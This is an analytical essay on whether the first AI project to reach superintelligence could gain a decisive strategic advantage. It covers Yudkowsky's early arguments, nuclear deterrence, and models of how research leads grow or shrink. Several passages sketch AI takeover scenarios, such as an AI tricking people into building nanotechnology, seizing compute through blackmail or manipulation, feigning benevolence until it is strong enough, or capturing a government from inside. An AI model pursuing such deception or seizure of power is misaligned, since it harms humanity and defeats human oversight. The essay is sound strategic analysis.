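# The first-mover problem in AI development: whether one project could gain a decisive advantage, and whether a careful one must get there first

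## The first-mover argument and its premises

The first-mover problem in AI development begins with the question of whether the first project to build superintelligence would gain power that no rival, and perhaps no government, could contest. If so, people who worry about the dangers of AI may have to build superintelligence themselves, and may have to finish first. A small circle around one non-profit institute developed this argument in the 2000s. Versions of it now appear in debates about competition between AI companies and between the United States and China.

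Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang define it almost the same way in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on national security. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff might last days or weeks, and a slow one might last years or decades. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals match what people actually want from it. A misaligned system pursues other goals, and it can do more harm the more capable it is.

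The first mover is the project that reaches superintelligence, or AI able to produce it, before any other. It could be a company, a state programme or a small research team. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination, whether or not its holder uses it. He calls a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top a "singleton". A singleton need not be a tyranny, because an agency with ultimate power might interfere very little with the rest of society, as a participant pointed out in Katja Grace's online reading group on Bostrom's work (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014).

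### Where the argument came from

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good proposed that machines would one day be clever enough to improve themselves. The improved machines would then find further improvements, and the process would soon leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. *Are We Close to an Intelligence Explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) lists "singularity" and "fast takeoff" among the later names for much the same event. Good's idea matters to the first-mover argument because a project whose AI began to improve itself might turn a small lead into a very large one.

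Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. The founders initially wanted smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. This account comes from a history of the institute that a reader compiled with an AI tool, in the discussion under Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). Wei Dai, a long-standing critic of the institute's strategy, describes its first plan in the same way.

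By June 2001 Yudkowsky was treating benevolence as something engineers would have to design. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) used the term "Friendly AI" for systems that benefit people and do not harm them, even after improving far past the human level. Yudkowsky thought this improvement might be enormous, and very quick by human standards. He therefore argued that developers could not rely on an AI staying unintelligent or holding false beliefs, and should assume that nobody could restrain it by force. He also considered a future in which a superintelligent AI ran all the matter in a solar system as an operating system runs a computer, an extreme form of singleton. The policy chapter marks regulation and relinquishment (giving the technology up) with minus signs and "selective support" with a plus sign.

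He soon came to see the danger as more serious. In late 2002, as he later recounted in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he realized that AI designs he had proposed in 1997 could have ended in disaster. The institute made alignment its main concern around the same time.

The argument took definite form in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter that Yudkowsky drafted in 2006 for an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophes. He sorted the possible responses to a risk by how many people have to cooperate:

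- A unanimous strategy needs everyone, so that one defector or a small group can wreck it.
- A majoritarian strategy needs most members of some large existing body, such as a legislature, an electorate or the states in the United Nations.
- A local strategy needs only enough will, talent and money in one place to carry out a particular task.

Yudkowsky considered unanimous strategies unworkable, although people kept proposing them. Majoritarian strategies sometimes succeed, but they take decades and a lot of luck. He usually preferred local strategies because he thought raising a hundred million dollars, though hard, was much easier than changing world politics.

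On this view, the right kind of strategy for AI depends on what a single powerful AI could do by itself. The 2008 chapter contains four cases.

| Case | What a hostile AI could do | What Friendly AIs could do | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety in numbers | The first AI could not cause a global catastrophe alone | A majority of them could protect people from a hostile minority | Majoritarian |
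| Easy local | The first AI could not cause a global catastrophe alone | Even one, working with human institutions, could fend off any number of hostile AIs | Local |
| First-mover effect | The first AI past a key threshold could wipe out humanity | The first AI past the same threshold could keep hostile AIs from arising or from doing harm | Local, but technically very hard |
| No defence | One AI could destroy humanity in spite of all Friendly AIs | None could stop researchers from building one AI after another | Unanimous, and so out of reach |

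Yudkowsky thought the most likely of these was the first-mover effect, in which the long-term future depends mostly on the character of whichever AI crosses the threshold first. He was less sure where the threshold lies and offered three candidates.

Self-improvement sustains itself, as a nuclear chain reaction does, when each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to more than one further improvement. If the average is 0.9994, a single improvement produces a chain of about 1,667 in total before the process dies out. If it is 1.0006, the chain has no built-in limit. Two projects could therefore be almost level in the quality of their work and still be on opposite sides of this threshold. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the first project to cross it reaches superintelligence within weeks or less and can overpower all opposition before any rival crosses, because rival projects are too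 few and too far behind.

The second candidate is what Yudkowsky called rapid infrastructure, meaning tools that let an AI act on the physical world at its own speed. He imagined an AI that learns to predict how proteins fold, emails DNA designs to laboratories that synthesise them to order, and pays or tricks someone into mixing the contents of the vials that arrive. The result would be a crude molecular machine for building better ones, perhaps a week after the AI solved the folding problem. If one AI solved that problem three days before another and invented nanotechnology six hours before the other did, it could disable its rival's work before it came to anything, however close the race had been. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the details were guesswork.

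The third is capturing a resource that only one party can hold. The first AI to absorb the internet's computing power might shut other AIs out and then hold back rival projects through economic dominance, covert action, blackmail or social manipulation.

His historical example of a first mover was humans. Chimpanzees are our close evolutionary relatives, but humans developed speech and abstract thought slightly earlier and ended up with all of the technology.

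Yudkowsky admitted that he could not support these arguments with a calculation. He had a separate reason to plan for a sudden jump in intelligence. An AI designed to stay friendly through such a jump will probably stay friendly through slow growth too, just as a bridge strong enough for trucks will carry cars. A design that depends on slow growth may fail if growth is fast. His working rule was that the first AI must be Friendly, with a switch to the majoritarian strategy if no jump came. The rule is attractive because somebody has to solve the problem only once, in one place, but they must do it on the first attempt and before anyone else builds AI to a lower standard.

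Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AI's benefits and competitive advantages would make a restrictive global treaty hard to enforce. The institute had therefore made developing Friendly AI its main approach. In a video from about 2011, quoted in the history under Wei Dai's post, Yudkowsky reasoned that someone had to build a Friendly AI and that the someone was "us". A colleague gave a similar motive in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI Strategy* (2013), saying that the institute had to start making technical progress because nobody else would. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then brought the subject to a much wider public and supplied the vocabulary of decisive advantages and singletons.

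Governments can reason in the same way. The philosopher David Chalmers discussed the risks of an intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at the West Point Military Academy. They agreed that the US military would not try to prevent advanced AI, since that would only raise the chance of a foreign power creating it first; his account appears in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays argued for an American lead, feared among other things that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a paper critical of racing, notes that some people now treat the risk of misalignment itself as a reason to race. A domestic version of the argument concerns companies. AI Impacts' *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* includes the blogger Scott Alexander's summary of the worry that criticism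 from safety advocates will mostly discourage careful developers, so that reckless ones get there first.

### The five premises

The argument is easier to examine as a numbered list. This is a reconstruction, since Yudkowsky's chapter ran several of the steps together.

1. Unless someone prevents it, some project will build superintelligence.
2. The first project to do so will gain a decisive strategic advantage before others come close.
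3. A careless first project would probably cause a catastrophe.
4. Only a project with such an advantage can stop later dangerous projects.
5. A careful project can be first without giving up its care.

*Conclusion:* careful people should build superintelligence, and should build it first.

Here, a "careful" project is one that gives up more speed than its rivals to lower the risk of catastrophe. It may still be unwise in other respects, and perhaps nobody would want to live under its rule.

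The argument also differs from a more familiar one about self-interest. In *Against Racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and a co-author use "AGI Racing" for the view that major actors, especially powerful nations, serve their own interests by building highly capable AI before their competitors. A government might hold that view while caring little about misalignment. According to the first-mover argument, people who would be content for nobody to build superintelligence have to build it anyway.

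### What fails without each premise

Premise 1 rules out two possibilities: that governments could enforce a lasting ban on superintelligence, and that no one could ever build it. In either case, a careful project would have no careless rival to beat, and by pressing on it would create the danger it meant to avert. The premise can hold even if superintelligence is far off. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues had little confidence that human-level AI would arrive within a few decades, but still thought it prudent to prepare. They expected prevention to fail because a treaty would be hard to enforce.

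The case for hurrying depends on Premise 2. If a leader's advantage is small or soon eroded, a careful first mover makes only its own systems safe. Other projects follow with their own standards, and safety depends on how most projects behave, as in the first row of the table. Formal models of AI races show how much this assumption matters. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the winner takes everything and the loser forfeits its sovereignty. The value of waiting is close to zero in that model, because a country that waits is at the leader's mercy if the leader succeeds and shares in a global catastrophe if the leader fails. *Are We Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) instead treats the winner's advantage as a variable, from 0 (coming first brings no advantage) to 1 (winner takes all). The lower the value, the less a country loses by letting a rival go ahead, and the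 weaker its reason to hurry. Premise 2 in its original form corresponds to a value at or very near 1.

The argument's appeal to safety depends on premise 3. If superintelligence were benevolent by default, as the Singularity Institute's founders assumed in 2000, safety would not depend on who built it, and the only reasons to be first would be power or profit. Yudkowsky came to see the main danger as an honest mistake. Researchers might build a powerful system from methods that work, without deeply understanding how the whole operates, and still expect it to be friendly. Yudkowsky (2006), in the draft of his chapter, stressed that not knowing how to build a friendly AI is not deadly in itself, provided that people know they are ignorant. The 2010 paper added that an AI could have a motive to harm people without malice, since human survival takes energy and materials, and an AI with other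 goals would have other uses for them. Such an AI might also imitate benevolence until it was strong enough to stop pretending.

A careless project endangers bystanders as well as itself, which gives outsiders a reason to act. *Are We Doomed to an AI Race?* models an uncontrolled superintelligence as harming both its developer and the rival. The benefit of a safe win is set at 1, and the harm can be greater than that. If a project has a one-in-five chance of losing control and the harm is 4, even the winner's expected value is only 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4, or zero. The rival faces the same one-in-five risk with no chance of the benefit.

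Researchers dispute premise 3. Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues (2023) regard an irreversible loss of control over AI as a serious possibility, but acknowledge that there is no consensus on how extreme risks would arise or how to manage them. The first-mover argument won't persuade a reader who rejects this premise outright, so the rest of the discussion grants it for the sake of argument and focuses on the other four.

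Premise 4 makes two claims. The first is that no one without a decisive advantage, whether an AI developer, a government or a treaty body, can stop dangerous projects for good. If that is false, a careful project has no need to dominate. It might do as much good by coming second, sharing its safety methods, or helping regulators enforce them. Yudkowsky described such a world, in which the law could require researchers to publish their safety strategies or penalise those whose systems caused damage, and some mistakes would be tolerable because no single one could end everything. The second claim is that a project with a decisive advantage can stop the others. If it cannot, the world is in the last row of the table, and being first gains only time. Yudkowsky compared that situation to dealing cards from a deck, where the ace of clubs has to turn up eventually. He thought deliberately limited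 AIs would not help unless they could defeat or forestall unlimited ones.

Without premise 5, the other four would still imply that the world's safety depends on a careful project winning, but no careful project could win. Anyone who entered the race would either lose or give up caution to keep pace. The institute's 2010 paper warned of an AI arms race that the competitor most willing to trade safety for speed might win. The premise can also fail if no amount of care is enough with the methods anyone has, a view Yudkowsky has since adopted. The website for his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a page titled *Isn't It Smarter to Rush Ahead and Make Sure Good Guys Have the Lead?* It argues that AI researchers have almost no understanding of what happens inside their systems, so the builder's intentions make no difference to the result, and everyone dies whoever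 wins.

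## What counts as a decisive advantage

Premise 2 of the first-mover argument depends on what counts as a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom's test, complete world domination, is very demanding. A country that could win a war against any rival but would lose its largest cities doing so might not meet it.

### Having the advantage and using it

A project with a decisive advantage need not use it. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) imagined a project that could take over the world but instead helped the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects. He added in a later post, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, that such a project might be too cautious or too ethical to use its advantage, or might try and fail through bad luck.

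Bostrom listed several reasons why people with a decisive advantage might not use it. Few people would bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and a state will not usually risk all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of growing tenfold. Conspirators also have to fear one another. If sixty people out of a hundred can seize power and shut out the other forty, then thirty-five of the sixty can later do the same to the remaining twenty-five, so each of them has some reason to keep the old rules. An AI that acts as a single agent has no fellow conspirators and may not be averse to risk. Bostrom therefore thought a superintelligent power more likely than a human organisation to use a decisive advantage.

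Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against Racing to AGI* that a project has a decisive advantage only while it controls its own AI. An intelligence explosion, the usual explanation for a very large lead, makes losing control more likely. The AI could then be strong enough to dominate the world without giving that power to the company or state that built it. Powerful AI also doesn't have to give anyone a decisive advantage. Katja Grace's reading group noted that AI systems might together accomplish far more than the rest of humanity while different parties control different copies. Most technologies have spread this way.

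An ordinary first-mover advantage in business is much weaker than a decisive strategic advantage. A company that enters a market early may win loyal customers, patents and years of experience, and stay rich for decades, but it still has to pay taxes and obey court orders. Bostrom thought a leading AI project might be especially vulnerable to expropriation, taxation or a break-up under competition law. A company with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore all three. Growth might eventually turn commercial success into that kind of power, but that claim needs a separate economic argument.

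### How wide the gap must be

In a close race, the leader's nearest rival would have AI almost as good as its own, though people forecasting what superintelligence could do often picture it facing today's armies and computer security. *Against Racing to AGI* describes the gap between competitors using numbered levels, with the best current AI at level 1 and each improvement adding a level. Supporters of racing seem to assume that at some level N, AI gives its owner dominance over everyone at level N − 1 or below. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think progress may be too gradual for any single step to matter so much. To dominate, a leader might need to reach level 30 while its competitors were still at level 15.

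Call the leader's level L and the follower's F. On the first view, the leader dominates when L is at least the threshold N and F is below it, so a one-step lead can be enough. On the second, the leader dominates when L − F is at least some gap G. If G is 15, a leader at level 30 can dominate a rival at 15, and could certainly dominate today's world, but cannot dominate a rival at 29. The numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has a scale on which AI systems gain strategic power in equal steps.

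One reason to expect G to be large is that wars consume equipment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who doubt that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Slow progress in robotics would limit how fast a leader could build them.

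In Yudkowsky's scenario, two nearly equal projects end up on opposite sides of a threshold for self-improvement. The small difference between them matters only because it soon becomes a huge one, so the scenario doesn't support the one-step view. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes a similar sequence, in which a small lead expands once AI automates AI research, and the leader then interferes with its rivals' AI projects and builds up an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage. Premise 2 therefore holds only if the lead grows, or at least lasts long enough for the leader to use it.

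### What a thirty-year lead is worth

Leopold Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive lead is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and its forces were well dug in and roughly as numerous as the US-led coalition's. According to *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 essay series, the coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. It had guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked better at night and in dust storms. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, in which case a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's.

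This is good evidence about battles between conventional armies, but much weaker evidence about world domination. The coalition's aim was to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, Saddam Hussein's government stayed in power for another twelve years, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The United States was also far ahead of its opponents technologically in Vietnam and Afghanistan, but failed to impose its political wishes on either country, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out in a November 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

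Kokotajlo makes a bolder comparison using the Elo rating system from chess, in which a player who leads by d points has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). A 400-point lead gives about 0.91. Kokotajlo guesses that Germany in 1939, if sent back in time, would have had a lead of about 400 points over the entire world of 1910. He also thinks that several times in the past 300 years, one state could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860.

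If AI made history move 10 times as fast as it did in the Industrial Revolution, the same advantage would take three years to build up. At 100 times as fast, it would take about four months. Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in his argument that a leader could keep such a lead, but stood by this estimate of what the lead would be worth.

The example leaves out supplies. Germany in 1939 depended on imported fuel and materials, some of them from the Soviet Union, and the Russia of 1910 could not have provided the same goods. German tanks might have crossed western Europe at full speed and then run out of petrol. Captured factories would have helped, but those of 1910 could not make fuel and steel in the quantity or quality the army needed. Perhaps Germany could have reorganised its industry in a year or two and then resumed the war. Even so, part of its military lead came from the economy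 around it. An AI project also depends on others for chips, electricity and data centres, and a hostile state might cut off the chips and electricity or attack the data centres.

### Two front-runners

Another problem is how to classify rivals that can each dominate everyone except the other. Kokotajlo thinks that any one of the great powers of 1910 could have taken over all of Africa, Asia and South America if the others had not resisted. If two AI projects were in a similar position, neither would strictly have a decisive strategic advantage, because world domination would have to include the rival, but everyone else would still be at their mercy.

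In a slightly different case, both projects have the advantage because each could disarm the other by striking first. Both then have the means of world domination at the same time, and the outcome depends on which one acts. Several projects might also have such an opportunity at different times and let it pass because they were unsure it was real. Bostrom's definition therefore doesn't limit a decisive advantage to one project. He separately predicted that a fast takeoff would probably produce a single winner. A careful project with a rival this close could not safely assume it could stop the rival from building dangerous AI.

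### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. Bostrom thought the United States may have had a decisive military advantage in those years, or could have gained one. It could have enlarged its arsenal and threatened to destroy the industry behind any other country's nuclear programme. Some prominent intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, favoured threatening or launching a first strike.

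The US government tried a gentler approach with the Baruch Plan of 1946. It offered to hand over its nuclear monopoly to an international agency that would control nuclear technology and the mining of uranium and thorium. The permanent members of the UN Security Council would have lost their vetoes on nuclear weapons matters. Stalin refused because other countries could easily have outvoted the Soviet Union and its allies.

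This unused advantage may not have been decisive. One member of Katja Grace's reading group argued that the United States could have bombed Soviet cities and built more bombs while the country was still off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. American bombers would have had to get past a good air force, and Stalin might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. The second member seems to have the better case for the first year or so, when the United States had only a few bombs.

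American leaders also had reasons not to find out. In Winter-Levy's account, they thought the public would not tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack, and they did not want another war or the blame for starting one. Bostrom stressed the deaths and economic damage that conquest by nuclear war would cause. A state that could disarm all the others at the press of a button, without killing anyone, would be much more tempted to do so. So American restraint in the 1940s is a poor guide to how a superintelligent power would behave.

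### Nuclear deterrence

A leader in AI would not have a nuclear monopoly. LawAI, a legal research organisation, argues that whether AGI breaks nuclear deterrence matters more than who develops it. Deterrence depends on a country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, known as a second strike. When two countries can both do this, each can destroy the other no matter who attacks first. This is called mutual assured destruction. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* describes undermining mutual assured destruction as "a high bar", although new weapons designed with superintelligence might make it possible.

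Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* defines decisive strategic advantage as a state's ability to disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. This is easier to check than Bostrom's definition, though leaders may disagree about how much damage is acceptable.

Wealth alone does not overcome nuclear deterrence. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength. Yet, as Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, neither advantage has given Washington much power over what these governments do on the matters they care about most. Once both sides have nuclear weapons, the outcome of a dispute depends more on which side will take the greater risk than on which is richer.

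To remove this obstacle, a leader in AI would have to destroy its rivals' weapons before launch, cut their leaders off from their forces, or shoot down whatever they fired. The table shows how Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who gave the interview with him, think AI might help and how defenders could respond.

| Target | How AI might help an attacker | What a defender could do |
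|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Combine data from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites; coordinate underwater drones | Jam sensors, play recordings of submarine noise, keep submarines in protected waters |
| Missile launchers on trucks | Search satellite images and intercepted signals much faster | Hide roads under netting, build decoys, drive faster, attack satellites |
| Command networks | Break into systems that give warning of attack or transmit orders | Use separate networks, deep bunkers and orders prepared in advance |
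| Missiles in flight | Predict their paths and tell warheads from decoys | Fire many at once, add cheap decoys, deliver weapons by sea |

Several of the defences need little advanced technology. Britain's submarines each carry a letter from the prime minister, which may order retaliation if an attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built Dead Hand, a system to launch a response automatically if its leaders were dead. Missile defence is especially expensive. The United States has discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but could not stop Russia's.

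An attacker also needs almost everything to work at the same moment. Suppose it has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines. Its chance of destroying all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. A single surviving submarine could carry up to 200 warheads.

No country can rehearse such an attack on the real targets. Practising against every submarine at sea, or testing malicious software in a rival's command network, could look like the start of a war. The attacker has to rely on simulations, which are only as accurate as its knowledge of systems that the rival keeps secret. Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system to locate all of China's nuclear weapons, let alone launch hundreds of missiles based on its results.

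Some strategists think an attacker could settle for less than complete success. They argue that losing two cities is vastly better than losing twenty, so an AI system that helped destroy 90 per cent of an enemy's arsenal would make American threats more believable. US policy has long followed this view, although most academic specialists think the surviving 10 per cent would be enough to deter an attack. Even if the optimists are right, a leader in AI would gain bargaining power well short of world domination.

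People who expect AI to overcome deterrence have answers to these objections. Aschenbrenner thinks better sensors could find even the quietest submarines now in service. He imagines millions or billions of mouse-sized drones slipping into enemy territory to sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories turning out thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) reports similar expectations among others who believe the first superintelligence will bring dominance, including cyberattacks that disable a rival's ability to retaliate. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also allows that a "wonder weapon" might disable an enemy's command systems.

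Speed is central to the argument in *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, which considers what might have happened if the United States had had a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. The United States would have been strongly tempted to strike before the Soviet Union could protect its weapons. In reality, progress was slow enough for both sides to adapt. AI that automated military research might move one country years or decades ahead before the other could respond.

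Winter-Levy accepts that this could open dangerous periods of vulnerability, and agrees that much depends on whether a leader can turn AI into military power faster than its rivals can protect their weapons. The United States has been in a somewhat similar position before. For part of the period from the 1960s to the 1980s, its navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough to eliminate them all. He also thinks a rival might not notice that AI had improved how the United States analyzed intelligence it was already collecting, though sensors across the oceans and thousands of interceptors would be much harder to hide.

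The fastest methods are therefore the hardest for a leader to verify. Software can improve overnight, but an attacker cannot be sure of having found every submarine or disabled every network. Mass-produced drones and interceptors would give more physical protection against mistakes, but building them takes time and gives rivals warning. Superintelligence might find a method that avoids this trade-off, but without one, a lead of a few months looks too short for the leader to defeat a major nuclear power with any confidence.

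### Defeating a state and taking one over

Most of these examples concern countries, but the leading AI projects belong to companies. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in Grace's reading group that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. With a thousandfold increase, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He thought a company that grew so rich was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to seize other people's. He later agreed with Kokotajlo that a major nation might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but did not think the same of corporations.

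Kokotajlo replied that he was thinking of a company that gained control of the US government from inside, and had never imagined one fighting it. The company would use lobbying and political activism, made more effective by AI, and perhaps underhand means. Small groups have often taken control of large organisations. In most of his scenarios, AI systems have already taken over the company. Nuclear weapons offer little protection, since a government cannot threaten to bomb its own capital to stop a company influencing it.

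The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru show how much a small force can depend on local help. Members of the reading group cited them as cases where a few hundred men defeated empires of millions. Others pointed out that the invaders took rulers hostage, that European diseases killed many of their opponents, and that local rebels joined them in large numbers. Kokotajlo thought an AI would have human allies too, and that its takeover might look like a war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them.

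How long someone would need to control the AI also matters. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* asks whether a rogue employee could gain a decisive advantage with a few hours' access, or whether even a military coup that held the system for several days would be too brief. Amadori and colleagues warn that an engineer might hide a back door in a superintelligent system and use it to seize power. Governments could also take control from outside, and Bostrom expected them to nationalise any project they thought was close to takeoff, if they noticed it in time.

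Even a company that took over the United States would fall short of Bostrom's standard. It would have an enormous economy and a nuclear arsenal, but Russia and China would still have their own nuclear weapons. To meet the standard, the company would have to defeat their deterrents or gain control of those governments too.

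## Whether a lead grows or shrinks when AI speeds up research

Premise 2 depends on two measures of a leader's advantage, which can move in opposite directions. The time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. The capability gap is how much more the leader's systems can do than the follower's at the same moment. A six-month lead made little difference to the warships of 1750, but if AI compressed decades of progress into a year, the same lead might separate biplanes from guided missiles.

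### One project or many

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the subject with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. They agreed that machine intelligence could speed up growth enormously, but disagreed about whether the progress would come from one project improving itself or from many projects that trade with and copy one another.

Yudkowsky's case rested on a feedback loop in which an AI would use its discoveries to rewrite its own software, with little need for outside help. Evolution produced human brains, and brains produced science and industry, but scientists could not use their discoveries to redesign their brains. He also expected AI designs to differ so much that a component of one would be of little use in another, so lagging projects would have little to buy or copy.

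Hanson thought this gave too much weight to a few deep insights. He believed that innovation consists mostly of small improvements made all over the economy, and that no single firm contributes more than a small share of them. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better computer tools. The team invented the mouse and did pioneering work on hypertext, but other laboratories and firms adopted these ideas, and Engelbart never got far ahead of the rest of the industry. Yudkowsky answered that the tools had sped up only a small part of the work, since the engineers still did the hard thinking with the same brains.

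Hanson also pointed to farming and industry. Each made the world economy grow much faster, but the people who started them did not end up owning everything, because others copied them, traded with them or joined them. The AI industry of the 2020s resembles his picture more than Yudkowsky's in one respect, since several companies build similar systems from similar parts. That doesn't settle the dispute, because Yudkowsky's prediction was about an AI that no longer needed people to direct the research, and people still direct it at all of these companies.

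Paul Christiano made the case for many projects more precise in a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this would be far faster than any growth in economic history. He argued that before anyone builds an AI able to transform the world, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is already very useful. Companies will use it, partly for AI research, so the first AI to outdo human researchers would appear in a world full of systems almost as good.

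Christiano allowed that a single missing ingredient might turn a useless system into a powerful one, but he considered this unlikely in a technology that many people were already working hard to improve. In reply to Yudkowsky's comparison between humans and chimpanzees, he argued that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent technology, so a small change in the brain could greatly improve it. AI companies, he argued, aim directly at useful abilities and would probably have found such easy gains earlier.

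### Kokotajlo's argument for a lasting lead

Many people concluded from Christiano's view that no single project would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo set out in 2019 to show that this did not follow. He accepted Christiano's slogan that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, and argued as follows:

1. A 30-year lead would once have been enough to take over the world.
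2. At the new speed, a lead of between 3 years and 0.3 years would do.
3. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, and some project could well have one in AI when takeoff begins.
4. The leader has a reasonable chance of keeping its lead for the few years that takeoff lasts.

He estimated at least a 30 per cent chance that one project, or one AI, could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a future.

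Critics mostly attacked the fourth step. A common objection was that one project could pull ahead only by innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo replied with a toy model in which each project makes discoveries at its own rate and either publishes them or keeps them private. Every project can use all the public discoveries plus its own private ones. The project with the most private discoveries then has more to work with than any other, even though the others together discover far more.

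Private discoveries can leak, but Kokotajlo did not expect leaks and spying to become 10 to 100 times as frequent, because AI companies would still employ people and use much the same internet. Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet Union still needed four more years to make a bomb. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial machinery secret, but secrets are much harder to keep across an entire economy than within one company.

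Secrecy also costs a project revenue. Christiano objected that a project which sold its technology could spend the proceeds on more research, while one that hoarded it would fall behind. Kokotajlo pointed out that DeepMind had never made a profit and was losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. A rich investor or a government might fund a secretive project through a short takeoff. A company can also sell the use of a system without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine and AI companies now do in much the same way.

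Kokotajlo imagined the leading companies "going quiet" early in the takeoff. He wrote that a one-year lead might narrow to six months by the middle of the takeoff, but that those six months would then equal 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. At 10 to 100 times the industrial-era speed, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years. Fitting 30 years of progress into six months would require technology to advance 60 times as fast.

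### The mistake

Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* because he had confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in time. If everyone starts innovating ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to stay the same number of years ahead. None of the critics in the original discussion had noticed the mistake.

In Kokotajlo's revised toy model, a project makes progress at a rate proportional to the number of ideas it can use. Suppose first that no project shares its ideas. If ideas double each year and the follower is one year behind, the leader might have 200 ideas when the follower has 100, and two years later 800 when the follower has 400. The gap grows from 100 ideas to 400, but the follower is still one year behind. Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars speeding up on the ramp to a motorway. The distance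 between them grows, but a car that entered the ramp three seconds later is still three seconds behind at the top.

If the leader makes only a tenth of its new discoveries itself and takes the rest from public research, it is like the leading car getting nine-tenths of its acceleration from a strong wind that also pushes the car behind. Its distance ahead grows slightly, but its lead in time shrinks sharply. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the 20th century.

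He thought that doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a single company a decisive advantage. He also agreed with a commenter that leaks and spying might speed up less than research, which would make hoarding research easier than in the past. He was unsure whether this could outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead.

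### A follower six months behind

Whether a lead grows or shrinks depends heavily on what share of its progress each project makes itself, as a simple example shows. Suppose the follower is six months behind at the old pace of research when the leader reaches a threshold that makes research ten times as fast.

If all progress is in-house, the follower continues at the old pace and needs six months to reach the threshold. By then the leader has completed five more units. Both projects then move at ten units a year, with five units between them. The capability gap has grown tenfold, but the time lead is still six months.

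If nearly all progress is public, both projects speed up at the same time. The gap stays at half a unit, but the follower now covers that distance in about 18 days.

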